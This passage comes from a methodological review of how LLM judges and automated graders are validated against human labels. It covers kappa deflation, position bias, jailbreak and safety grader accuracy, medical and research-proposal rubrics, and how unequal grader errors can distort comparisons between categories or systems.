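Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, 0.51, with an exact match of 84.9%. Norman and colleagues call the difference between exact match and kappa "kappa deflation". It averaged 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench. They conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad ones.

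### How much of the gap comes from ties

Much of this gap has another cause, which is that the two statistics seem to describe different sets of pairs. Exact match on MT-Bench leaves out every pair that the expert called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues don't state whether it does, but they put chance agreement at about one third, the value for three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie).

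It is possible to work backwards from kappa to the raw agreement on all pairs:

observed agreement = 1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 = 0.674

Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts on about 67% of all pairs and 84.9% of the pairs that had a winner. Including ties accounts for about 17.5 points of its 33.8-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 16.3. If a third of the expert labels were ties, the model matched only about a third of those.

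The other two benchmarks provide a check. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, so kappa is 2 × exact match − 1 and the gap between exact match and kappa is 1 − exact match. The next table compares that prediction with the average gap across the 21 judges.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Predicted gap, in points | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.831 | 16.9 | 38.6 |
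| JudgeBench | 0.791 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| RewardBench | 0.912 | 8.8 | 10.2 |

The prediction is nearly right for JudgeBench and RewardBench but off by more than 20 points for MT-Bench, the only one of the three whose labels include ties. By either calculation, ties account for about half of that gap. The rest would appear in any two-label test with 83% agreement.

Norman and colleagues instead explain the pattern by saying that balanced labels raise chance agreement, which widens the gap on MT-Bench. Balanced labels actually lower chance agreement. When two labellers use each label at the same rate as each other, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares, which is smallest when the shares are equal. It is 0.82 for a 90/10 split, 0.50 for an even split between two labels and 0.33 for an even split between three. At 85% agreement on all pairs, the gap would be 15 points with two balanced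 labels and about 7 with three. Norman and colleagues also describe RewardBench's labels as imbalanced, although they had randomised the order of the answers, which makes the two labels about equally common.

Their advice to report a chance-corrected statistic beside raw agreement is still sound if both come from the same pairs. But their rule of thumb that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench means a kappa of about 0.48 does not apply to tests without ties.

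*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) shows a similar effect on a smaller scale. Three volunteers, native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, each compared about 100 pairs of answers that an LLM judge had also compared. Kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66, but when neither the volunteer nor the judge called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time. The paper concludes that the disagreement is confined to the boundary between a tie and a win, which is a little too strong, since volunteer and judge still chose opposite winners in 7% to 12% of the pairs without ties. Excluding every pair that either one called a tie also means that a judge can raise its agreement rate by calling all the difficult pairs ties.

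### Rankings change with the benchmark

Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

These jumps mean less than they seem to, because the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close together. The ten judges ranked eighth to seventeenth have kappas between 0.430 and 0.451, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.03. On JudgeBench, the 21 judges' scores spread over a range more than four times as wide.

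Judges' published ranks on JudgeBench and RewardBench have a correlation of 0.89, but their ranks on MT-Bench have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their ranks on either of the other two. The lower correlation may arise because predicting an expert's preference takes a different skill from finding the correct answer, or because the preference labels are too noisy to reveal which judges are better. Testing several people on the same MT-Bench pairs would help to decide between these explanations, since low human agreement would favour the second.

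All these results come from judges with step-by-step reasoning turned off or minimized, which kept the judges comparable. Reasoning would probably help most on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and code, so the ranking there might change if the judges ran as teams normally use them.

In an earlier comparison with more tasks but fewer judges, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025) ran 11 LLM judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 language tasks with human labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that agreement with people varied substantially between models and between tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues recommended checking a judge against human labels for the specific task before using it.

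### Repeatability is not accuracy

A team without human labels can still check whether a judge gives the same verdict twice. Tiwari tested whether that consistency is a sign of accuracy. Nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and two small open judges scored each answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so on 92.3%. Both correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen. LLaMA was more consistent but less accurate, and it scored answers 23 points too high on average.

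The answers all came from GPT-2, a very small and outdated model, so these correlations are weak evidence of how a current judge would do on current outputs. Regardless of these results, repeatability doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that gave every answer a score of 50 would be perfectly repeatable. The two judges also correlated more with each other (0.531) than either did with people, so agreement between judges can't replace human labels either.

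Repeating a judgement exposes only random variation, and a model has very little of it at a temperature of 0, the setting Norman and colleagues used. Systematic errors recur in every run. Swapping the order of the two answers exposes one such error. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges they tested this way, with an alpha of 0.992 across repeated runs on MT-Bench, but the swap changed its verdict on 19% of pairs there and 37% on JudgeBench. When one answer is correct, a judge that reverses its choice must be wrong in one of the two orders, so Qwen 3 8B's accuracy on JudgeBench, averaged over both orders, can't be above about 82%.

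Their main measure of position bias is how far the first answer's share of wins is from one half. This can miss a problem, because reversals in favour of the first answer cancel out reversals in favour of the second. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of 0.047 on MT-Bench, well below the 0.10 they treat as severe, yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 13% of MT-Bench pairs and 38% of JudgeBench pairs, slightly more than for Qwen 3 8B. The share of changed verdicts is therefore safer to report. It was only about 2% on JudgeBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so order need not be a serious problem with a strong judge.

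Test sets differ in how they score these reversals, which makes their results hard to compare. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of 14 models on 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model is right in both orders, but also reports average accuracy across the two orders. A judge that answers 60% of the questions correctly in both orders and always picks the first option on the rest would score 60% under the strict rule and 80% under the average.

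### Two comparisons of safety graders

Pairwise tests don't require graders to draw a line between harmful and harmless, a choice that matters a great deal in safety evaluation. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four graders on 596 responses to harmful requests and used the majority vote of three people as the reference label. One grader was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, had trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models with a short rubric. The published rates imply that people marked about 270 responses (45%) as harmful, which makes it possible to calculate the share each grader flagged.

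| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 3% |

The share of responses labeled harmful would therefore be 53% or 3%, depending on the grader. Comparing precision alone would not have revealed this difference, because the two graders with the highest precision missed most of the harmful responses.

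This comparison can't support Gao's general recommendation of trained classifiers over LLM judges. The responses came from the set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, which gives that classifier an advantage. The LLM judges had at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao did not tune their prompt and acknowledges that its wording may explain some of their low recall.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight graders, including the same classifier and GPT-4o with four different prompts from published papers. The comparison used 1,040 responses from two models. One annotator, the first author, had labelled 48 of them (4.6%) as harmful. The measured rates below are calculated from the published error counts.

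| Grader | Kappa | Harmful responses missed | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 4.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 6.3% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% |
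| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Two graders have a kappa of 0.65, but the 1–5 judge's rate equals the human rate, while the other grader's is less than three quarters of it. The 1–5 judge matches the human rate only because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out.

With only 48 positives in the sample, the kappa of 0.81 has a margin of error of about 0.09, which is too wide to establish that the leading grader is better than the next two.

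All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 responses (89%), nearly all of them harmless, but they split on 39 of the 48 that the annotator considered harmful. Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Matching refusal phrases counts any response that doesn't refuse as harmful, whereas the annotator didn't count obvious jokes in response to requests for fake news. A grader's kappa here therefore depends on both how closely its definition matches one person's and how often it makes mistakes. Other errors are mistakes under any definition, such as OpenAI Moderation flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

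The cutoff on a scale is also part of the definition. When Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more from the 1–5 judge as harmful, the rate was 4.6% and kappa was 0.65. When they counted only the top score, as some published work does, the rate dropped to 1.3% and kappa to 0.31, even though the judge's scores were the same. At that cutoff, the judge could have caught at most 14 of the 48 harmful responses. Changing the cutoff had much less effect on the 0–10 judge, with rates between 5.6% and 6.2%, because most of its scores were at one end of the scale or the other. A validation result therefore applies only to the cutoff used to measure it.

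The choice of grader could also reverse a comparison between the two models. The annotator found harmful responses at similar rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, and OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The classifier caught 17 of Llama 2's 22 harmful responses but only 10 of Llama 3's 26, mostly because it missed harmful responses to one category of request. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the models was statistically significant with Moderation but not with the classifier.

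### Judging research proposals

People can largely agree on the answers to the tasks so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well judges assess the quality of proposals for AI safety research, on which experts often disagree. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers rating each proposal. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

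At first, researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that one of these confident researchers scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of those pairs.

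The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the expert choice on 60% of 92 pairs. The usual interval for that result is 50% to 69%, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human estimate is 17 points higher and comes from 85 pairs, with an interval of 67% to 85%. If the two estimates were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be 13 points.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, some in as many as ten pairs. If this clustering doubled the variance, the margin on the gap would be about 19 points, and the data would be compatible with no gap. The best of the 19 scores is probably also partly luck. If all 19 models had chosen at random for each pair, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached 60%.

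Other evidence suggests that Fable 5's score was more than luck. The score rose from 48% to 60% as the model used more reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a version where the model scored one proposal at a time. But even if the pairs were independent, the test would need about 194 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing.

The lowest score among the 19 models, about 41%, is also consistent with guessing, because on 92 pairs only a score of about 39% or lower would be clearly worse than chance. Baig and colleagues did find one systematic difference between the models' preferences and the researchers'. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told them not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

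A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the published schedule. More time might well have changed some labels, so a model that disagrees with those labels isn't necessarily wrong about which research is better.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors so that the correct answers don't depend on taste. Each of its 1,858 pairs contains a proposal reconstructed from a published paper and a copy with one added methodological flaw. The judge must pick the sound version when the pair is shown in either order. Claude Opus 5 did so 77.9% of the time, with a sampling margin of about 2 points. A human check suggested that about 86% of the pairs are valid, so some of the model's apparent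 errors may come from invalid pairs. The larger sample gives a much more precise estimate than *TASTE* can, but of a narrower skill, because a methodologically sound proposal may still not be worth funding.

### Choosing a grader for a new evaluation

Shared test sets are useful for comparing graders because every grader scores the same items. Suppose two judges are each about 85% accurate on 400 outputs. If each judge scored a separate random sample, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 5 points. If they scored the same 400 outputs, and one was right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the margin would be about 3 points. A team can use such results to discard weak candidates with little effort, especially if the test set resembles its own task.

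The error rates transfer poorly from one set of responses to another. The HarmBench classifier's recall was 0.97 in Gao's comparison and 0.56 in Wan and colleagues', where it missed 21 of the 48 harmful responses. At a recall of 0.97, it would have missed one or two. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the interval for the second figure is 0.42 to 0.69. The responses came from different models, and the annotators applied different criteria.

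Norman and colleagues propose a minimum protocol for validating a judge before use: reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating the runs, testing on at least two benchmarks, and checking highly repeatable judges for position bias. A team could complete all five steps without labelling any outputs from its own evaluation, in which case it would not know the judge's recall or specificity on that evaluation.

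## What published evaluations report about their graders

Teams that label outputs from their own evaluation publish the results in very different forms. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers from 2023 to 2025 on LLM judges and similar graders, and recorded each paper's label type and the statistics it reported. Eleven papers used graded scores, seven compared pairs of answers and three used yes-or-no labels. The other three tested panels of judges or covered several kinds of label. Papers with graded scores mostly report correlations, often two or three. Those that compared pairs or used yes-or-no labels report accuracy, agreement, win rate, F1 or kappa.

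The survey's main finding is that papers differ in how they handle verdicts that don't fit the scale. Some drop ties, unreadable verdicts, refusals and abstentions, while others count them under one of the ordinary labels, and the papers almost never present this as a deliberate choice. The MT-Bench paper is an exception because it reports agreement both with and without ties.

The survey gives less support to Rao and Callison-Burch's warning about reporting several coefficients that are identical on yes-or-no labels. Their table doesn't identify any paper that did this, and the papers that reported several correlations used graded scores, on which the correlations can differ.

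An evaluation can state its rule for odd verdicts in one sentence, which lets readers check whether the rule matters. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage intimacy and dependence. It counts no violation when a model continues the user's message instead of answering it. This happened in 3.5% of the checks on GPT-6 Astra and in less than 1% for every other model, so the rule slightly favours GPT-6 Astra. But leaving out all such cases, along with unreadable verdicts, changed no model's violation rate by more than 1.1 percentage points.

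### Five validation reports compared

Huang and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.6, in two studies, which the table below compares with four other reports. In *BLUEX v2*, Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026) graded written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a judge look for four habits of good communication in transcripts of two AI agents working together. In a paper on LLM judges for mental health safety, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) graded replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. The row for Alnasser and colleagues covers their four-way label for what happened to the model's original claim.

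| Report | Validation sample | People per item | Kappa between people | Kappa between grader and people | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues | 200 criteria, from 55 answers to 11 exam questions | 2 | 0.82 (0.72–0.92) | 0.69 (0.56–0.82) and 0.64 (0.51–0.77) | Described as lenient |
| Huang and colleagues, first study | 90 responses | 2 | 0.76 (0.62–0.90) | 0.71 (0.56–0.86) | Not shown |
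| Huang and colleagues, second study | 180 responses, 20 for each of nine rules | 2 | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.65 (0.54–0.76) | Not shown |
| Alnasser and colleagues | 320 responses, random within strata | 1, or 2 for 100 of them | 0.54 (0.41–0.67) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | Not shown |
| Sun and colleagues | 100 transcripts, half of them failures | 4 | 0.40 to 0.69, by habit | 0.51 (0.34–0.68) to 0.73 (0.60–0.86) | Not shown |
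| Reese and colleagues | 448 decisions on 64 replies to 16 prompts | 2 | 0.80 (0.74–0.86) | 0.75 (0.69–0.81) | Not shown |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published kappa and raw agreement as if every item were independent. Sun et al. and Reese et al. don't report raw agreement, so their ranges assume evenly split labels, which gives the narrowest possible intervals.

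Treating the 200 labels in *BLUEX v2* as independent is optimistic, because they cover only 11 exam questions, or about 18 labels per question. If the judge's errors on the same question had an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.7, and the range around 0.69 would widen to about 0.48 to 0.90. Santos and colleagues say their protocol is "firmly" in the "substantial" band of the Landis and Koch scale, but even the narrower range that assumes independence extends into the bands on either side.

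Sun and colleagues balanced their sample between successes and failures and stratified it by the judge's own labels so that both values of every label would occur. Some of the labels are lopsided in ordinary transcripts, so kappa there could be quite different. They also compared the judge with the majority of four experts, but their account of the validation gives no rule for two-to-two ties.

### Leniency that the numbers don't confirm

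Santos and colleagues write that their judge's most common error was accepting a criterion that people had rejected. They consider leniency preferable to strictness in a benchmark meant for ranking models. However, leniency preserves a ranking only if it is about equal for all the models.

The published figures also make the direction hard to confirm. Chance agreement can be calculated from raw agreement and kappa, and the values for all three pairs of labellers determine how often each labeller used the rarer label. The figures are consistent with the two reviewers using that label for 33 and 42 of the 200 criteria and the judge using it for 52.

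If the rarer label was "not met", the judge was stricter than both reviewers, the opposite of what the paper states. If it was "met", the reviewers accepted only 17% to 21% of the criteria, although even the weakest of the 21 models scored 4.18 out of 10 on the full benchmark. The 11 questions may have been unusually hard, in which case the paper's description would be correct but the sample would not be representative of the benchmark. A confusion matrix would have shown which label was rarer.

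### Testing claims of near-human agreement

When two human annotators and an automatic grader give the same item yes-or-no labels and don't all agree, exactly one of them differs from the other two. Comparing how often each one differs is fair, and readers can calculate these frequencies from the published agreement rates.

In *BLUEX v2*, the two reviewers disagreed with each other on 11 criteria, and the judge disagreed with the first reviewer on 21 and the second on 26. Each disputed criterion appears in two of these counts, so there were (11 + 21 + 26) / 2 = 29 of them. The judge differed from both reviewers on 29 − 11 = 18, while the first reviewer differed from both other graders on 3 and the second did so on 8. The judge therefore seems clearly worse than one reviewer and probably worse than the other.

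Huang and colleagues conclude from their first study that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. The judge was alone in its grade on 7 of the 90 responses, and the two annotators on an average of 5 each, which supports the claim only loosely. In the second study, the judge was alone on 20 of 180 responses and the annotators on 12 each. If the judge were just another annotator, it would be alone in a third of disagreements, or about 20 of the 61 in both studies. It was alone in 27, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. So the judge is probably somewhat less reliable than a person on this rubric.

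Sun and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and the experts' majority vote on whether agents' claims had a stated source, compared with 0.40 among the experts. They suggest that the majority vote removed some of the experts' individual variation. That is plausible, but any grader's agreement is higher when measured against a majority, so the judge may be no better than a single expert.

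OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, compares deliverables in pairs. Its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The paper describes the grader as "only 5%" below the experts. If ties are rare and either deliverable is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%. The grader's agreement with experts is then 16 points above chance, about three quarters of the 21 points for agreement between experts. The paper calls the grader experimental and limited, and bases its headline win rates on human experts' judgments.

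### HealthBench and other medical rubrics

*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on training medical language models, tested Gemma 4 31B as a grader on HealthBench's 29,511 physician-labelled cases. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.698, with an interval of 0.692 to 0.705, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against each other. The sample is large enough to show that the grader agrees with physicians at least as well as they agree among themselves.

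Macro-F1 makes this agreement look higher than kappa would. When two labellers mark the same share of items positive,

kappa = 2 × macro-F1 − 1

By this conversion, the physicians' figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34 and the grader's to about 0.40. The formula works well on a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with an F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.51.

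Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the low macro-F1 of HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, reflects disagreement among physicians more than any fault in the grader. Physicians' macro-F1 ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes. Such disagreement limits how high any grader can score.

Researchers disagree about which statistic to use when labels are imbalanced. *LiveMedBench* (2026), which checked its grader on 50 random cases with two physicians, uses macro-F1 because one label may dominate. Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 for the same reason. Both statistics still vary with how common each label is.

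*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has one of the more careful designs. Its authors drew three items at random from each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics labelled the responses without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. However, all 159 responses came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

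The benchmark also has an explicit rule for accepting the grader, which is rare in published reports. The grader passes if its macro-F1 reaches the lower quartile of the reviewers' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes the reviewers' average. The second condition is a mistake, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval and so makes a mediocre grader more likely to pass. A sounder rule would set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and pass the grader only if the data rule out a larger one, as the alternative annotator test does.

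### Variation between criteria

A single agreement figure for a whole rubric can hide low agreement on individual criteria. Reese and colleagues used seven criteria, and kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi K2 on its worst criterion to 1.00 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. That range comes partly from differences between the judges, but the majority vote of three judges also varied by criterion. Its overall kappa was 0.74, with 0.97 on professional help and 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's delusion.

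Each criterion has only 64 labels, so the interval around 0.34 runs from about 0.11 to 0.57 at its narrowest, still far below 0.97. The weak criterion is also important because it covers cases such as one where a user described being hunted by hostile forces and Llama 3.1 advised them to create a protective barrier. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define than a missing referral, which seems right. Their two raters had no clinical training, and clinicians might label some replies differently.

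In the second study by Huang and colleagues, the judge's kappa ranged from 0.42 for deferring to the user to 0.95 for inventing personal experiences. On flattery, the annotators agreed with each other on 18 of 20 responses, but the judge contradicted both on 5 of those 18. Twenty responses per rule are too few to rank the nine rules, and the interval around 5 in 18 runs from 13% to 51%. The result still suggests that the judge's errors on flattery aren't due only to responses that people disagree about.

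A pooled figure also depends on how many items each criterion contributes. This study gave all nine rules equal weight, although flattery accounts for 19% of the benchmark's checks and invented experiences for 6%. Weighting the rules by their share of the benchmark lowers the judge's agreement only from 82% to 81%. The effect would be larger in a benchmark where most checks came from the hardest criteria.

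Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, provide the most detailed evidence on this variation. Three experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 200 supportive conversations between people, using 21 questions from four frameworks. Quadratically weighted kappa between the model and the median expert rating ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with each value based on 50 conversations. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the 95% intervals for these two values are −0.11 to 0.43 and 0.77 to 0.92, so the difference between them is too large to be sampling noise alone.

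Kappa between experts varied slightly more, from 0.11 to 0.84. Across the 21 questions, the experts' kappas correlated with the model's at 0.67, so much of the variation comes from the questions. Experts agreed well on visible behaviour, such as whether a response gave practical advice (0.77), and poorly on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29).

Kumar and colleagues describe the model's reliability as close to an expert's, with a median kappa of 0.60 compared with 0.58 between experts. This comparison also favours the model, because its kappa is measured against the median of three experts. Kim cites the range from 0.17 to 0.86 as a reason not to replace human reviewers on the basis of agreement alone.

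### What happens before and after the check

A published figure may be the best of several. In their introduction, Santos and colleagues give the judge's agreement as 89.5% and kappa as 0.69, using results from the reviewer who agreed more with the judge. Their table also gives the other reviewer's results, 87.0% and 0.64. Readers cannot see the criteria, judges or whole validation studies that a team dropped because agreement was poor.

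Tuning can also inflate a result. Santos and colleagues studied the judge's disagreements with human annotators and revised its prompt over several rounds, but they don't say whether the 200 validation labels were separate from the labels they used for tuning. Suppose a team tries ten prompts that are all truly 85% accurate and reports the best result on 200 items. If the prompts made independent errors, that result would average about 89%. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, so the inflation would usually be smaller. Reese and colleagues avoided part of this problem by refining their criteria on three prompts they then excluded from the study.

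Huang and colleagues revised their rubric until Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts matched their own reading. The annotators' labels are still a valid test of that judge, but the rubric's wording may suit it better than other models. In the second study, kappa with the annotators was 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.44 for GPT-5.4. These figures don't show which model would judge best with a rubric written for it.

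A team may replace its grader after checking it. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same responses with GPT-5.4, the violation rate for Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 28.5% to 41.2%. The ranking of models barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.96 between any two of the three graders. A team could therefore switch graders and still identify roughly the same leaders, but it could not compare new violation rates with old ones.

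Such shifts can occur even between graders that agree with people about equally well. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against physicians is 0.709 and Gemma 4 31B's is 0.698. Yet *MeditronFO* reports that, on one part of the benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported. On the full benchmark and its hard subset, the model scored higher with low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported with high effort. The paper attributes these differences to the grader and concludes that no single constant can convert one grader's scores into the other's.

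Even an unchanged grader can vary from run to run. In *JHealthBench-L*, grading again changed 7.3% of verdicts.

The models under evaluation change as well. Huang and colleagues added four models released in September 2026, and 674 of the 12,588 checks on them first produced an unreadable verdict. The researchers regraded those checks with a different prompt, written for longer conversations. An agreement figure for the original prompt may not apply to the new verdicts, or to a new model that writes in an unfamiliar style.

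### What a report should state

Rao and Callison-Burch end with an eleven-point checklist, mostly about statistics. The list below combines their main points with details that the reports above left out or made hard to find.

- **Sample:** how the team chose the responses, which models wrote them, and how many separate prompts and responses lie behind the number of labels.
- **People:** who the annotators were, what they could see, and how well they agreed before any discussion.
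- **Odd verdicts:** how the team treated ties, abstentions and unreadable output, and how common each was. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a change in the abstention rate is often the first sign of an unstable prompt.
- **Errors:** a confusion matrix for each criterion, with intervals that allow for several labels on the same response. If everyone gave the same label on a criterion, the report should give the counts and mark the correlation as undefined.
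- **Tuning:** whether anyone revised the prompt, rubric or cutoff after seeing the validation labels, and how many judges and prompts the team tried.
- **Version:** the exact grader model, prompt and settings, and which published scores came from them.

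## When differences between categories come from the grader

Researchers often report a separate rate for each category, such as type of harm, language or prompt style, and then discuss why one category is worse than another. The models may really behave differently across categories, or the grader may make more mistakes in one of them. A single agreement figure for the whole validation sample can't distinguish between these explanations.

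### How unequal errors distort a difference

The formula given earlier for the share of responses a grader flags also applies within each category, with the false-positive rate standing for one minus specificity:

measured rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

When recall and the false-positive rate are the same in two categories, a true difference only shrinks, in proportion to Youden's J.

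Suppose instead that a chatbot answers questions about billing and about law, and that 20% of its answers on each topic contain an unsupported claim. The judge has a recall of 0.80 on both topics, but it wrongly flags 5% of the sound billing answers and 20% of the sound legal ones, perhaps because legal answers paraphrase their sources more loosely.

- Billing: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20
- Law: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32

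The chatbot now appears to make far more unsupported claims about law than about billing. With 1,000 answers per topic, the standard error of the 12-point difference is only 1.9 points, so an ordinary test would find it highly significant even though no real difference exists. The validation figures would look fine, with accuracy of 0.92 on billing, 0.80 on law and 0.86 on the two together, and a pooled kappa of 0.61.

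The same error rates can also hide or reverse a real difference.

| True rate, billing | True rate, law | Measured, billing | Measured, law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 32% | A false 12-point difference |
| 36% | 20% | 32% | 32% | A real 16-point difference disappears |
| 30% | 20% | 27.5% | 32% | A real 10-point difference changes direction |

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the measured difference between two groups, A and B, into two parts:

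measured difference (B − A) = J in A × true difference + [recall gap × prevalence in B + false-positive gap × (1 − prevalence in B)]

Each gap is B's rate minus A's. The first part is the true difference after shrinkage, and the bracket is the effect of differential error. The measured difference reverses the true one only if the bracket has the opposite sign to the first part and is larger in magnitude, so small true differences are the easiest to reverse.

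In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) gives an example from product testing. A new version of a system raises the true pass rate by 2.0 points, to 65%. The judge has a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version, but its recall is three points lower on the new one. The evaluation then shows the pass rate falling by 0.25 points.

### Equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

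A grader that is equally accurate in each group can still create a false difference between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two AI systems attacked with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a system's safeguards. The attacks truly succeed 50% of the time against each system, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

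Those figures imply that the judge makes 15 false alarms and 5 misses per 100 responses from the first system, which raises the measured rate by 10 points. For the second system, it makes 8 false alarms and 12 misses, which lowers the rate by 4 points. The measured rate would be 30% if all 20 errors were misses and 70% if they were all false alarms.

Chouldechova and colleagues collect cases from earlier research in which graders made more errors on one system or method than on others. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that their rule-based and GPT-4 judges often marked as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count some hallucinated answers as successful attacks. An attack that confuses a model with strings of nonsense could therefore score well by confusing the judge too.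 Jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors for each target system, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them by system and by attack method.

Li measured how much such errors varied across 35 coding agents. LLM judges decided whether each agent's code change had fixed a reported problem, and Li checked their decisions against the projects' own tests. Depending on the agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of the changes that failed the tests, and Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted between 7.5% and 95%. The extremes of these ranges are unreliable because some agents had few failures. The judges accepted failed changes more often when they came from more capable agents, even when comparing failures on the same task, possibly because those agents' mistakes look more like correct code.

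Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem on biology questions. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's, and one comparison in the study had the wrong sign after correction.

In one of Li's tests, a judge's uncorrected verdicts reversed the ranking of two customer-service agents that handled the same retail tasks. Based on the final state of the shop's database, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62%, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points. The shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn, and every one of Claude's conversations broke this rule. The judge cited the rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. These rejections are errors if success means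 a correct database, but an evaluator who also cares about the policy might prefer the judge's verdict to the reference label.

### A difference that shrank on matched cases

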